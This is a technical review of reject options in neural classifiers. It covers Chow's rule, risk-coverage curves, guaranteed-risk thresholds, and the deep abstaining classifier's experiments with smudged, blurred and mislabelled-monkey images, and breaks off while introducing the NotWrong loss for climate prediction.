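# Learning to abstain from prediction: reject options and marker features in neural networks

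## What it means for a classifier to decline, and how declining is scored

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed set, such as a tumour to "benign" or "malignant", or a photograph of a dog to a breed. An ordinary classifier has to pick a class every time, even if the dog photograph is blurred or actually shows a cat. A classifier with a reject option can instead give no class and pass the input on, for instance to a person. Researchers call this abstention or rejection, and they call the study of such classifiers selective classification. The idea dates back to machines that read printed characters in the 1950s. It matters again for neural networks in medicine and driving, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a delay.

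Two different situations call for abstention. The input may be ambiguous, as when a tumour's measurements fall where benign and malignant cases overlap. Any classifier will sometimes get such cases wrong, however large the training set. Or the input may be of a kind that the training data did not contain (an out-of-distribution input), such as a cat given to a classifier trained on dog breeds. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls these responses ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, while Schuster's philosophical study *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) calls them ambiguity abstention and outlier abstention. The classical theory deals with ambiguity and relies heavily on the assumption that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones.

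### From scores to a decision

A neural classifier passes its input through layers of adjustable weights and ends with one score $z_i$ for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which people usually read as class probabilities. These numbers add up to one over the real classes, leaving nothing for "none of these". Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss. For classifiers the loss is normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. A probability of 0.9 on that class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The loss keeps falling as this probability approaches 1, even if the label is wrong.

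When should such a classifier decline? Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of worn and noisy print as a problem in statistical decision theory, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and the trade-off between errors and rejections that follows from it. The rule takes two lines to derive. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$. If the most probable class has probability $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average and declining costs $c$. So the classifier should answer only when

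$$\max_i p_i \ge 1 - c$$

If $c = 0.2$, one error is as bad as five rejections, and the classifier answers when its highest class probability is at least 0.8. At 0.85, the expected loss from answering is 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 for declining, so it answers. At 0.7, the expected loss from answering is 0.3, so it declines. At exactly 0.8, the two options have the same expected loss. With two classes, the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of "positive" is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require knowing the probabilities exactly, since the decision is the same whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96.

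Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate varies with the threshold. The classifier is wrong about inputs at the threshold with probability $c$. If an operator at $c = 0.2$ declines another 1 per cent of all inputs, the overall error rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points, and the other 0.8 points are inputs that the classifier would have got right. Abstaining always discards some correct answers, and the lower $c$ is, the more it discards for each further error avoided.

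The rule requires a value for $c$. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubted that anyone could supply one in many applications. In their example, an autopilot hands control back to the driver, and setting $c$ would mean deciding how bad a needless handover is relative to a crash. Two other formulations avoid the problem. One fixes the tolerable error rate and answers as many inputs as possible, and the other fixes the share of inputs to answer and makes the error rate as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these two formulations and Chow's lead to the same kind of strategy. The classifier chooses the class with the lowest expected loss and declines inputs for which that loss exceeds a cut-off, in some cases deciding at random for inputs exactly at the cut-off.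 The three formulations differ only in where they place the cut-off.

Their proof also implies that the best selection depends on how the inputs rank by risk, and that the exact probabilities matter only for placing the cut-off. A score that runs from 0 to 0.1 therefore works as well as one that runs from 0 to 1 if it ranks the inputs correctly.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

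Formally, a selective classifier is a pair: a classifier $f$ and a selection function $g$, with $g(x) = 1$ when the classifier answers input $x$ and $g(x) = 0$ when it declines. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and the abstention rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs alone. In symbols, with $\ell$ equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $E$ for the average over inputs,

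$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Selective risk and coverage are hard to interpret separately, since a classifier that answers only one very easy input in a thousand can have a selective risk of zero. Researchers therefore vary the confidence threshold from strict to lax and plot selective risk against coverage, which gives the risk-coverage curve.

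Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, and the ones at ranks 5, 8 and 9 are wrong.

| Answered | Coverage | Errors among the answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 1 to top 4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| top 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.200 |
| top 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.167 |
| top 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.143 |
| top 8 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.250 |
| top 9 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.333 |
| all 10 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.300 |

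The selective risk is 0.2 at half coverage and 0.3 at full coverage, where it equals the classifier's ordinary error rate. The curve is jagged because there are so few predictions. Two correct answers at ranks 6 and 7 lower the risk again, and then errors at ranks 8 and 9 raise it.

To compare two methods it helps to have one number, and the usual one is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Lower is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed it as a measure of how well a confidence score ranks a network's predictions. In the form that Franc and colleagues give, it is the plain mean of the selective risks at all the cut-offs:

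$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{errors among the top } i}{i}$$

For the ten predictions, this is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.200 + 0.167 + 0.143 + 0.250 + 0.333 + 0.300) / 10, or about 0.139. It can be read as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

The AURC of 0.139 falls between the values for random and perfect rankings of the same three errors. With the errors in random order, every row of the table would have an expected risk of 0.3, so the expected AURC would also be 0.3. A perfect ranking would put the errors at the very bottom, giving an AURC of 0.0647. AURC cannot reach zero here because at high coverage the classifier has to answer some inputs that it gets wrong. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the best achievable value and call the rest excess AURC, here 0.1393 − 0.0647 = 0.0746. The subtraction accounts for the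 tendency of more accurate classifiers to have a lower AURC even if their confidence scores are poor.

The mean also weighs errors very unequally. An error at rank 1 counts at all ten cut-offs and adds 0.293 to AURC, while the same error at rank 10 adds 0.01. A method that makes a few mistakes among its most confident predictions therefore scores very poorly, which may not suit every user, and researchers still dispute how far to rely on the measure. Even so, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, describe AURC as the foremost metric for selective classifiers. Studies also differ slightly in how they compute it. The method in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides by the width of the coverage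 range, which would give 0.138 for the ten predictions. The choice of method hardly matters within one study, but figures from different studies should be compared with care.

Real curves on large test sets look smoother. In 2018 Geifman and colleagues plotted one for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 10,000 test images. The network was wrong on about 29% of the test images. When it answered only the half on which it was most confident, it was wrong on about 6% of those. Its confidence was informative but still well short of ideal, because a perfect ranking would have had no errors up to a coverage of 71%.

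### The softmax response, and a threshold with a guarantee

The confidence in that experiment was the largest softmax probability. A classifier that answers only when this number exceeds a threshold uses the softmax response, the standard baseline for more elaborate methods. This is Chow's rule with the network's output in place of the true probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv traced it to work on neural networks in the 1990s but knew of no rigorous explanation for it. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs more computation because it runs the network on the same input several times with randomly chosen units switched off, and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. On CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10, the two curves nearly coincided. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the softmax response had an error of 10% at 60% coverage, while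 Monte Carlo dropout had more than 20%. Those results are from 2017, on networks of that time, but the highest class probability, after a correction of the probabilities, is still the standard score in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*.

Where should the threshold go? Choosing it by eye from known answers is risky. In the table above the selective risk is zero for the top four predictions, yet a classifier that is wrong half the time will get four in a row right once in sixteen attempts. Geifman and El-Yaniv's solution is an algorithm that they call selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies a finished network, a confidence score, a target risk $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ with which the guarantee may fail. The user also needs labelled examples that played no part in training the network. The algorithm then goes through these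 steps:

1. It sorts the $m$ held-out examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle.
2. It counts the errors among the examples above the threshold and computes an upper bound on the true selective risk. The bound is the error rate at which so few errors would turn up with a probability of only $\delta/k$, where $k$ is the number of thresholds that it will try.
3. If the bound is below $r^*$, it lowers the threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise it raises the threshold. It repeats this about $\log_2 m$ times, halving the range each time.

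For the bound, let $n$ be the number of examples above the threshold and $e$ the number of errors among them. The bound $b$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

Dividing by $k$ accounts for the several tries. Each bound may fail with probability $\delta/k$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. Certifying a low risk takes considerable data. With 5,000 held-out examples, 13 tries and $\delta = 0.001$, the algorithm needs at least 943 answered examples to certify a risk of 1%, even if every answer is correct.

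Geifman and El-Yaniv ran the method with $\delta = 0.001$ throughout. On CIFAR-10, where their network was right 93.5% of the time, a target error of 1% left 78.6% coverage on fresh test images, with an observed error of 0.92%. A target of 2% left 84.7% coverage on CIFAR-10 but only 21.3% on CIFAR-100, a harder task. On ImageNet, a 2% target left 23.2% coverage with VGG-16, an older network design, and 25.9% with the newer ResNet-50. ResNet-50's coverage rose to 59.4% when an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. ResNet-50 had higher coverage than VGG-16 at every target they tried, so the absolute figures reflect the networks of 2017 more than the method. The more durable finding is that the observed test error stayed below the bound in every case they report.

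This guarantee holds only on average, though, and does not extend to any single input or to a group of patients who are rare in the data. It also requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, so strictly speaking it no longer applies when a hospital buys a new scanner.

### Thresholds on a finished classifier, and abstention learned in training

In the methods described so far, the network learns to classify, and abstention is added afterwards. This lets anyone add a threshold to any network and change it later without retraining. The other approach makes abstention part of what the network learns. *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) adds an extra output that stands for "no prediction" and uses a loss that penalizes its use. Another way is to train on examples labelled "abstain".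 Schuster draws much the same distinction between "attached" and "merged" abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who worked with thresholds, named the joint training of classifier and selection function as the most challenging question they left open.

The main reason to train a network to abstain, rather than just threshold its scores, is that networks can be confidently wrong. A threshold of 0.9 doesn't stop an error with a score of 0.95, and raising it to 0.96 also rejects every correct answer scored between 0.9 and 0.96. Thulasidasan and colleagues saw this problem in an ordinary network whose training set had random labels on every picture of a monkey. Most of the predictions it made with scores above 0.9 on test images of monkeys named another class.

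Training can make some of a network's confidence scores less reliable even when the labels are clean. Geifman and colleagues tracked these scores while training a network on CIFAR-100. For the 5,000 test images with the highest confidence, the ranking improved until around the 130th pass through the data, then worsened until it was about as bad as at any earlier point. For the 5,000 with the lowest confidence, it improved until training ended. Their explanation is that late training mostly adjusts the network to the hard examples and disturbs the confidence estimates for the easy ones. If that is right, a threshold on the finished network uses scores that late training has made less reliable for easy examples.

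*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) recounts a theoretical argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) that abstaining below a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the learned predictor is the Bayes classifier, the best classifier anyone could build with full knowledge of the probabilities. This is compatible with the claim by Franc and colleagues that a threshold is always optimal, because their threshold applies to the true risk of each input. A real network can only estimate that risk, and the practical disagreement is over whether training for abstention yields a better estimate than the softmax response does.

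The evidence on overconfidence is also dated. Many studies confirmed that networks of the ResNet generation gave scores that exceeded their accuracy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established designs with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and found that the newer networks' scores were too low on familiar ImageNet pictures. On altered or unusually difficult pictures, confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups, leaving the older networks extremely overconfident and the newer ones mostly about right or slightly overconfident.

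This has a limited effect on abstention. Scores that are too low make Chow's rule decline too often, because the rule applies its threshold directly to the probabilities, but they need not change how the inputs are ranked. A standard correction that rescales the scores cut ConvNeXt's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.094 to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, however, Hekler and colleagues found that every correction they tried widened EVA's gap. The general criticism that networks are overconfident is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, but some errors still rank near the top, where no threshold can exclude them without also excluding many correct predictions.

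Franc and colleagues note that many methods for learning to reject during training need the penalty for a rejection in advance, and that a user who changes the penalty has to retrain the model. A user who rejects by threshold only has to adjust the threshold. The extra training is worthwhile only if the resulting network ranks its errors lower than the softmax response would.

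## Smudges, blur and mislabelled monkeys: a network that learns when labels cannot be trusted

Thulasidasan and colleagues designed their network, the deep abstaining classifier, for training data with some wrong labels. Such errors, called label noise, are common in large collections of photographs and often follow a pattern. For example, a program that tags photographs automatically might mislabel mostly the blurred ones. A network trained on its tags could learn both what each class looks like and which kind of picture tends to have a wrong label. The researchers hoped it would decline to classify such pictures.

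Thulasidasan's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning with Abstention* (2020), describes the same experiments in more detail and gives longer proofs. In the main tests, Thulasidasan added a marker, an artificial feature such as a smudge, to some of the training pictures and replaced those pictures' labels with random ones.

No training picture is labelled with the abstention class, the network's extra output. Schuster calls this unlabelled abstention. The training data look the same as for an ordinary classifier, so only the loss can lead the network to connect certain pictures with the extra output. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applies the same design to cancer pathology reports, also without abstention labels.

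### The loss, and what it rewards

With $k$ real classes, the softmax covers $k+1$ outputs. Let $q$ be the probability on the abstention class and $p_i$ the probability on real class $i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The loss on one input is

$$L = (1-q)\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-q}\right) + \alpha \log\frac{1}{1-q}$$

Dividing by $1-q$ rescales the probabilities of the real classes so that they add up to one, so the large bracket is the ordinary cross-entropy of the classifier with the abstention class ignored. The factor $1-q$ multiplies this cross-entropy, so a network that puts 0.8 on abstention incurs only a fifth of it. The last term, weighted by the abstention penalty $\alpha$, penalises abstention. It is zero when $q=0$ and grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1.

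Suppose the network gives a picture labelled "cat" a probability of 0.8 for abstention and 0.02 for each of ten real classes. The rescaled probability of "cat" is 0.1, which has a cross-entropy of 2.30. The discount reduces this to 0.46. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty adds 0.80, for a total of 1.27. Without abstention, the same guesses would give a loss of 2.30, so abstaining lowers the loss. If the rescaled probability of "cat" were 0.9, the cross-entropy would be only 0.11, and abstaining at 0.8 would raise the loss to 0.83.

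If $\alpha$ is very large, the network never abstains and the loss reduces to ordinary cross-entropy, but if $\alpha$ is near zero, the network can bring the loss close to zero by abstaining on every input.

Where does the balance lie in between? The answer follows from the published loss in a few lines. Suppose that the network can recognize a kind of input, such as pictures with a smudge, but has no way of telling which label any particular one has. Let $H$ be the lowest average cross-entropy that it can achieve on inputs of that kind with its rescaled probabilities. The average loss on them and its slope are then

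$$L(q) = (1-q)H - \alpha\log(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dq} = -H + \frac{\alpha}{1-q}$$

The slope is zero at

$$q^* = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{H}$$

and since the curve bends upwards everywhere, this is the minimum. If $H$ is below $\alpha$, the loss rises from the start and the best choice is $q^*=0$. Thulasidasan gives the equivalent condition for a single training step: the score of the abstention class goes up as long as $\alpha$ is less than $1-q$ times the rescaled cross-entropy.

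With ten classes and completely random labels, the network does best by giving every class a probability of 0.1, so $H = \log 10 = 2.30$. If half the marked pictures keep their correct labels and the other half get random ones, the label is the correct class 55% of the time and each of the other classes 5% of the time, so $H$ is about 1.68. The table gives the abstention probability for these two cases and two others, at three values of $\alpha$.

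| Kind of input, with ten classes | $H$ | $\alpha = 0.02$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labels completely random | 2.30 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| half the labels kept, half random | 1.68 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| even odds between two classes | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0 |
| easy input | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The network declines an input when the abstention class is its largest output. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it therefore declines the first two kinds. For the third, it gives 0.36 to each of the two candidate classes and 0.28 to abstention, so it picks one of the candidates. When a classifier has only two classes, such as "benign" and "malignant", random labels also give $H = 0.69$, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the network would still answer. A sensible value of $\alpha$ therefore depends on the number of classes.

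The formula resembles Chow's rule, with $H$ as the expected loss from answering and $\alpha$ as the loss from declining. Abstention begins once $H$ exceeds $\alpha$. The logarithm in the penalty then makes the abstention probability rise gradually, whereas Chow's rule switches abruptly from answering to abstaining.

The formula depends on how unreliable the marked labels are, not on how common the marker is. If the labels on smudged pictures are random, $H$ is 2.30 whether 1% or 30% of the pictures have a smudge, and the best abstention probability at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.78 in both cases. In practice frequency could still matter, because a network has to see enough smudges to learn to recognize them, and it could easily memorize a handful of marked pictures. Thulasidasan did not vary the share of marked pictures while keeping the marker the same, so the experiments do not test this part of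 the derivation.

### Learning while declining

A picture can have a high loss because it is mislabelled or because it is hard to classify, and early in training nearly every picture is hard. A network that stopped learning from each picture it declined to classify might never get past this stage. The first of two mathematical results in Thulasidasan rules this out by showing that, if $\alpha$ is not negative, a training step never lowers the score of the labelled class.

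The proof is short. Let $j$ be the labelled class, $z_j$ its score before the softmax, and $r = 1 - p_j - q$ the probability on the other real classes. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = -r + q\,p_j\log\left(1+\frac{r}{p_j}\right) - \frac{\alpha\, q\, p_j}{1-q}$$

Since $\log(1+x)$ is never greater than $x$, the middle term is at most $qr$. The first two terms therefore add up to at most $-r(1-q)$, which cannot be positive, and neither can the last term. The slope is therefore never positive, and because training moves against the slope, the score rises or stays the same.

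The guarantee weakens as $q$ approaches 1, because the bound $-r(1-q)$ shrinks to zero, so a network can learn very slowly from pictures that it firmly declines. It also doesn't stop the score of a wrong class from rising faster than that of the labelled one. Thulasidasan gives an example with $\alpha = 2$ and scores of 0.9 for abstention, 0.001 for the labelled class and 0.01 for another class, but rarely saw this happen in the experiments. The guarantee applies to whatever label a picture has, even a random one, which matters a great deal in long training.

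### How the program sets alpha

Thulasidasan first tried keeping $\alpha$ constant, then replaced this with a schedule. For the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the network trains with ordinary cross-entropy and no abstention. During these epochs, the program keeps a running average of the cross-entropy multiplied by $1-q$, which $\alpha$ must stay below for abstention to grow. It then sets $\alpha$ to one sixty-fourth of that average and raises it by an equal amount each epoch, up to a final value chosen in advance.

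Suppose the running average is 1.28, so that $\alpha$ starts at 0.02. By the formula, the network should still abstain with probability 0.8 on a picture with a cross-entropy of 0.1, which it already classifies with about 90% confidence. Only pictures with a cross-entropy below 0.02, or confidence above about 98%, get an abstention probability of zero. So the network should begin by abstaining on nearly everything. As $\alpha$ rises and the cross-entropy on learnable pictures falls, it should answer more of them, until it abstains mostly on pictures whose labels it cannot predict. The abstention rates in the experiments followed this pattern.

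The 20 epochs without abstention only save time. According to Thulasidasan, a network that can abstain from the start reaches the same balance between accuracy and abstention but needs more epochs.

### The smudge

Structured noise means wrong labels that go together with some feature of the picture. All three experiments with it used STL-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 5,000 labelled pictures for training and 8,000 for testing. The network was VGG-16, trained for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell by half at epochs 60, 120 and 160.

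In the first experiment, Thulasidasan put a smudge on 10% of the training pictures, spread over all the classes, and gave those pictures random labels. 10% of the test pictures also got a smudge but kept their correct labels. An ordinary network had an accuracy of over 82% when trained on the untouched data and under 75% when trained on the altered data. The smudged test pictures alone could account for nearly all of this drop, because a network with 82% accuracy on clean pictures and 10% on smudged ones would score 74.8% overall.

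When abstention began, the abstaining network declined all but the easiest training pictures. Its abstention rate then fell, and between epochs 120 and 150 it held steady at about 10%, the share of pictures that were smudged. At the epoch with the highest accuracy on separate, cleanly labelled validation pictures, the network declined most of the smudged test pictures, and almost every picture it declined was smudged. It learned this connection without any instruction about smudges, because a smudge was the only visible sign that a label was unpredictable.

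Thulasidasan then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a network's output. On a smudged picture that the network declined to classify, the smudge dominated the map. On the same picture without the smudge, the object's features stood out and the network named the right class. The pair is better evidence than either map alone, because only the smudge changed between the two pictures and the decision changed with it. However, the maps cover only a few selected pictures, and the near-perfect match between smudges and abstentions across the test set supports the same conclusion more strongly.

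The pair of pictures also shows a weakness. The object was visible in both, and the network could evidently classify it, but it declined the version with the smudge. Sarker, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Plug-and-Play Framework for Effective Data Denoising and Robust Abstention*, raised this as an objection: the network may reject any picture with a similar obstruction even if the object of interest is still clear. They thought that this could also make it vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead it. The objection seems right, and it follows from the loss. $H$ measures how predictable the training labels were for pictures of that kind, which need not have anything to do with how legible the picture is. If smudged pictures in use are as clear as any others, each abstention on them wastes an answer. If the smudge comes from a broken camera whose pictures people kept mislabelling,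 the abstentions may still be worth having, though even then the fault lay with the old labels. (A marker that goes together with one particular class has a quite different effect and makes a network confident.)

### Declining pictures, or removing them from the training data

In the smudge test, the abstaining network picked out smudged pictures well, but its risk-coverage curve closely tracked that of an ordinary network with a confidence threshold. Thulasidasan produced the abstaining network's curve by ranking its answers by softmax score. The explanation in the thesis is that both networks learn in much the same way from the pictures that the abstaining one does not decline.

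The derivation suggests another reason, which is that ordinary cross-entropy on random labels is also lowest when every class gets a probability of 0.1. An ordinary network that has learned to recognize the smudge should therefore have very low confidence on smudged pictures, and a plain confidence threshold will decline them too. The abstention class makes the uncertainty explicit but doesn't necessarily improve the ranking.

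In this test, abstention was more useful for cleaning the training data than for declining pictures afterwards. Thulasidasan removed the training pictures that the network had declined at its best epoch, then trained an ordinary network from scratch on the rest. The new network had significantly higher accuracy than the baseline and a consistently better risk-coverage curve, both with a softmax threshold and with Geifman and El-Yaniv's selection with guaranteed risk. It had probably never learned that a smudge means a random label, so it could classify smudged pictures by their content.

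The same procedure works to some extent without any visible marker. Thulasidasan gave random labels to a fixed share of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared three ordinary ResNet-34 networks. The first trained on all the data, the second on what remained after the abstaining network had filtered it, and the third on what remained after an "oracle" had removed exactly the wrong labels.

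| Collection and share of random labels | All data | After filtering | After the oracle | Removed by the filter | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 24% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 67.2% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 75% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 77.2% | 18% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 29.5% | 32.2% | 58.5% | 87% | 33% |

At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, the filter did as well as an oracle that knows which labels are wrong. At 80% noise on CIFAR-100, it discarded 87% of the data and a third of the remaining labels were wrong, so it gained under three points, compared with 29 for the oracle. The filter also lost to a rival in one harder test, where CIFAR-100 labels were changed to a related class 40% of the time. A method that corrects the loss for the known rates of confusion reached 70.8%, compared with 65.3% for the filter. These comparisons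 date from 2019 and 2020. Sarker and colleagues had already reported better cleaning in 2020 with a method that leaves the loss unchanged and removes pictures that lie far from the centre of their class in the network's internal representation.

### Blur and monkeys

Thulasidasan acknowledged that a smudge is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every picture. For a less obvious second marker, Thulasidasan blurred 20% of the training and test pictures across all the classes and gave the blurred training pictures random labels, so that a lack of fine detail was now the sign of a bad label.

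The abstaining network was remarkably good at declining the blurred test pictures, and it was right on about 79% of the pictures it answered. The ordinary network was right on 63% of all the test pictures, including the blurred fifth, where its accuracy was about 9.8%, no better than guessing. It must then have been right on about 76% of the sharp pictures, since $0.8 \times 76.3 + 0.2 \times 9.8 = 63$. The abstaining network's lead on roughly the same pictures is therefore about three points, much smaller than the 16-point gap between the overall figures. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to decline pictures based on a diffuse property of the whole picture, but much weaker evidence that such a network classifies the remaining pictures better.

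The third experiment added no marker and instead gave a random label to every training picture of a monkey. The feature associated with bad labels was therefore the "monkey" class itself, which includes chimpanzees, macaques and baboons in varied poses and settings. The network abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set, and most of the pictures it abstained on were monkeys. Saliency maps for these abstentions highlighted the animals. The network had in effect learned what a monkey looks like, and the loss had trained it to assign monkeys to the abstention class because no real class would fit.

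The ordinary network, whose confident predictions on monkeys were mostly wrong, named about 20% of the test monkeys correctly, presumably helped by the roughly one in ten training monkeys that had randomly been given their correct label. It should have given each class a probability of about 0.1 on any monkey, according to the cross-entropy argument, and a threshold would then have been enough. A plausible reason it didn't is that monkeys vary so much that the network learned the random labels of individual training pictures, then gave each new monkey the label of the most similar ones.

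Here the abstaining network did have a better risk-coverage curve than the ordinary one, whether the user set the ordinary network's threshold directly or through selection with guaranteed risk. The thesis describes the advantage as small but consistent, and it remained when the comparison left out the pictures the abstaining network had declined. Together, the smudge and monkey tests suggest that an abstention class helps with ranking mainly where an ordinary network is confidently wrong, and that even there the benefit may be modest. Retraining without the declined pictures was not an option in the monkey test, because it would have removed almost the entire monkey class.

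### Why abstention disappears in long training

The second mathematical result in Thulasidasan is that with a fixed $\alpha$, the abstention rate ends up at either 0 or 1 if training goes on long enough. In a test with 10% wrong labels and 20 fixed values of $\alpha$, from 0.014 to 3.02, the runs drifted to one extreme or the other.

This is consistent with the formula $q^* = 1 - \alpha/H$, which gives a best abstention probability of 0.78 for smudged pictures only while $H$ is 2.30. $H$ stays at that value as long as the network cannot tell one smudged picture's label from another's, but a large network can memorize the random label of each training picture. As it does so, its cross-entropy on those pictures falls, and the best abstention probability falls too. At $\alpha = 0.5$, that probability drops from 0.78 to 0.5 when $H$ reaches 1, and to zero when $H$ reaches 0.5, at which point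 the network puts about 61% of its rescaled probability on the random label. The network has learned nothing useful about smudges, but the loss does not distinguish memorized labels from easy pictures.

This is hard to avoid because, as the result about the labelled class shows, training keeps raising the score of a picture's label even while the network abstains on that picture. This helps when a difficult picture has a correct label, but when a smudged picture has a random label, the network keeps memorizing the label while it abstains, until it stops abstaining.

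A tiny $\alpha$ leads to the other extreme. Early in training, $H$ is high for nearly all pictures, so $q^*$ is close to 1 for them. The factor $1-q$ then shrinks the training signal for the real classes almost to nothing, so $H$ never comes down and the network keeps declining everything.

The rising schedule prevents the network from getting stuck in this way, but it makes abstention disappear sooner, because $\alpha$ rises while $H$ falls. In the smudge test, abstention held steady at 10% but fell after the learning rate was cut at epoch 160. Elsewhere the thesis links memorization to steep falls in abstention at epochs 60 and 120, so the exact onset is uncertain. It seems clear that smaller steps let the network fit the random labels more closely. Accuracy on new pictures also fell once memorization began.

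Thulasidasan's remedy in these experiments was to stop training early, when the network did best on validation pictures with clean labels. All the good results with smudges, blur and monkeys therefore depend on stopping at the right time and on having clean labels to identify it, which someone with unreliable labels may well not have. The thesis also develops a controller that keeps adjusting $\alpha$ to hold abstention at a chosen rate.

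More recent versions change the penalty itself. Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, worked on networks that assign a class to every pixel of a surgical image. They describe a 2025 variant, the informed deep abstaining classifier, that penalizes the squared difference between the abstention rate in each batch of training data and an estimate $\tilde\eta$ of the share of wrong labels. Their own penalty is

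$$\alpha\left|\log\frac{1-\tilde\eta}{1-q}\right|$$

which is zero when the abstention probability equals $\tilde\eta$. They also let $\alpha$ rise along a curve instead of a straight line, so that a user can keep it low for longer before it climbs.

With this penalty, the same derivation puts the minimum at $\tilde\eta$ or $1-\alpha/H$, whichever is larger, so memorization can no longer drive abstention to zero. If an estimated 25% of labels are wrong, the best abstention probability stays at 0.25 even for a label the network has memorized. But it is also 0.25 for a clean label, and at that level the abstention class will rarely be the largest output. The new penalty keeps the abstention output in use, but in long training it does not by itself preserve the difference between good and bad labels that made the smudge experiment work.

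Moustafa and colleagues found that abstention made training more robust, especially at high noise. They tested three losses with and without it on two collections of surgical images, with five runs for each setting. With 25% corrupted labels on images of cataract surgery, the best version with abstention scored 5.35 points higher than the same loss without it on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. That version also changed the network's output layer, so that each class rather than each pixel had its own abstention probability. For the other two losses, they kept the settings that suited the ordinary versions, which makes it more likely that those gains came from abstention itself. The scores measure how well the trained network outlines tissue and instruments after learning from bad labels, so they are closer to the data-cleaning results of 2019 than to results on declining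 new images.

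## Climate maps and pathology reports: choosing how often to abstain

The abstention penalty $\alpha$ is hard to set by hand. A sensible value depends on the number of classes and on how predictable the labels are, and if the value is fixed, a model trained for a long time tends towards abstaining on every case or on none. People who use a classifier usually think instead about the share of cases their staff can check or the accuracy their institution requires. Two research groups let the user set such a target and had the training program search for a suitable $\alpha$. The first group set a target abstention rate for artificial climate data, and the second eventually set a target accuracy for cancer pathology reports.

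### A loss for not being wrong

In *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, Barnes and Barnes (2021) address a difficulty in climate prediction. The earth system is often chaotic, so nobody can predict it well all of the time, but some of its states, which researchers call forecasts of opportunity, lead to more predictable behaviour than others. A network that must answer every time spends part of its training on samples that nobody could predict.

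In the essay *IDK*, Elizabeth Barnes traces the idea of abstaining to her exams, where students may write "I don't know" and hand in the solution a day later for half credit. A student who is sure to solve the problem at home should answer during the exam only if the chance of being right exceeds one half. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.5.

The NotWrong loss adds an abstention class to the output, as the original abstention loss of Thulasidasan and colleagues does. Its name describes what it rewards: the network is "not wrong" if it names the labelled class or abstains. With $p_t$ for the probability on the labelled class and $q$ for the probability on abstention, this idea gives a loss of the form

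$$L = -\log(p_t + q) - \alpha\log(1-q)$$

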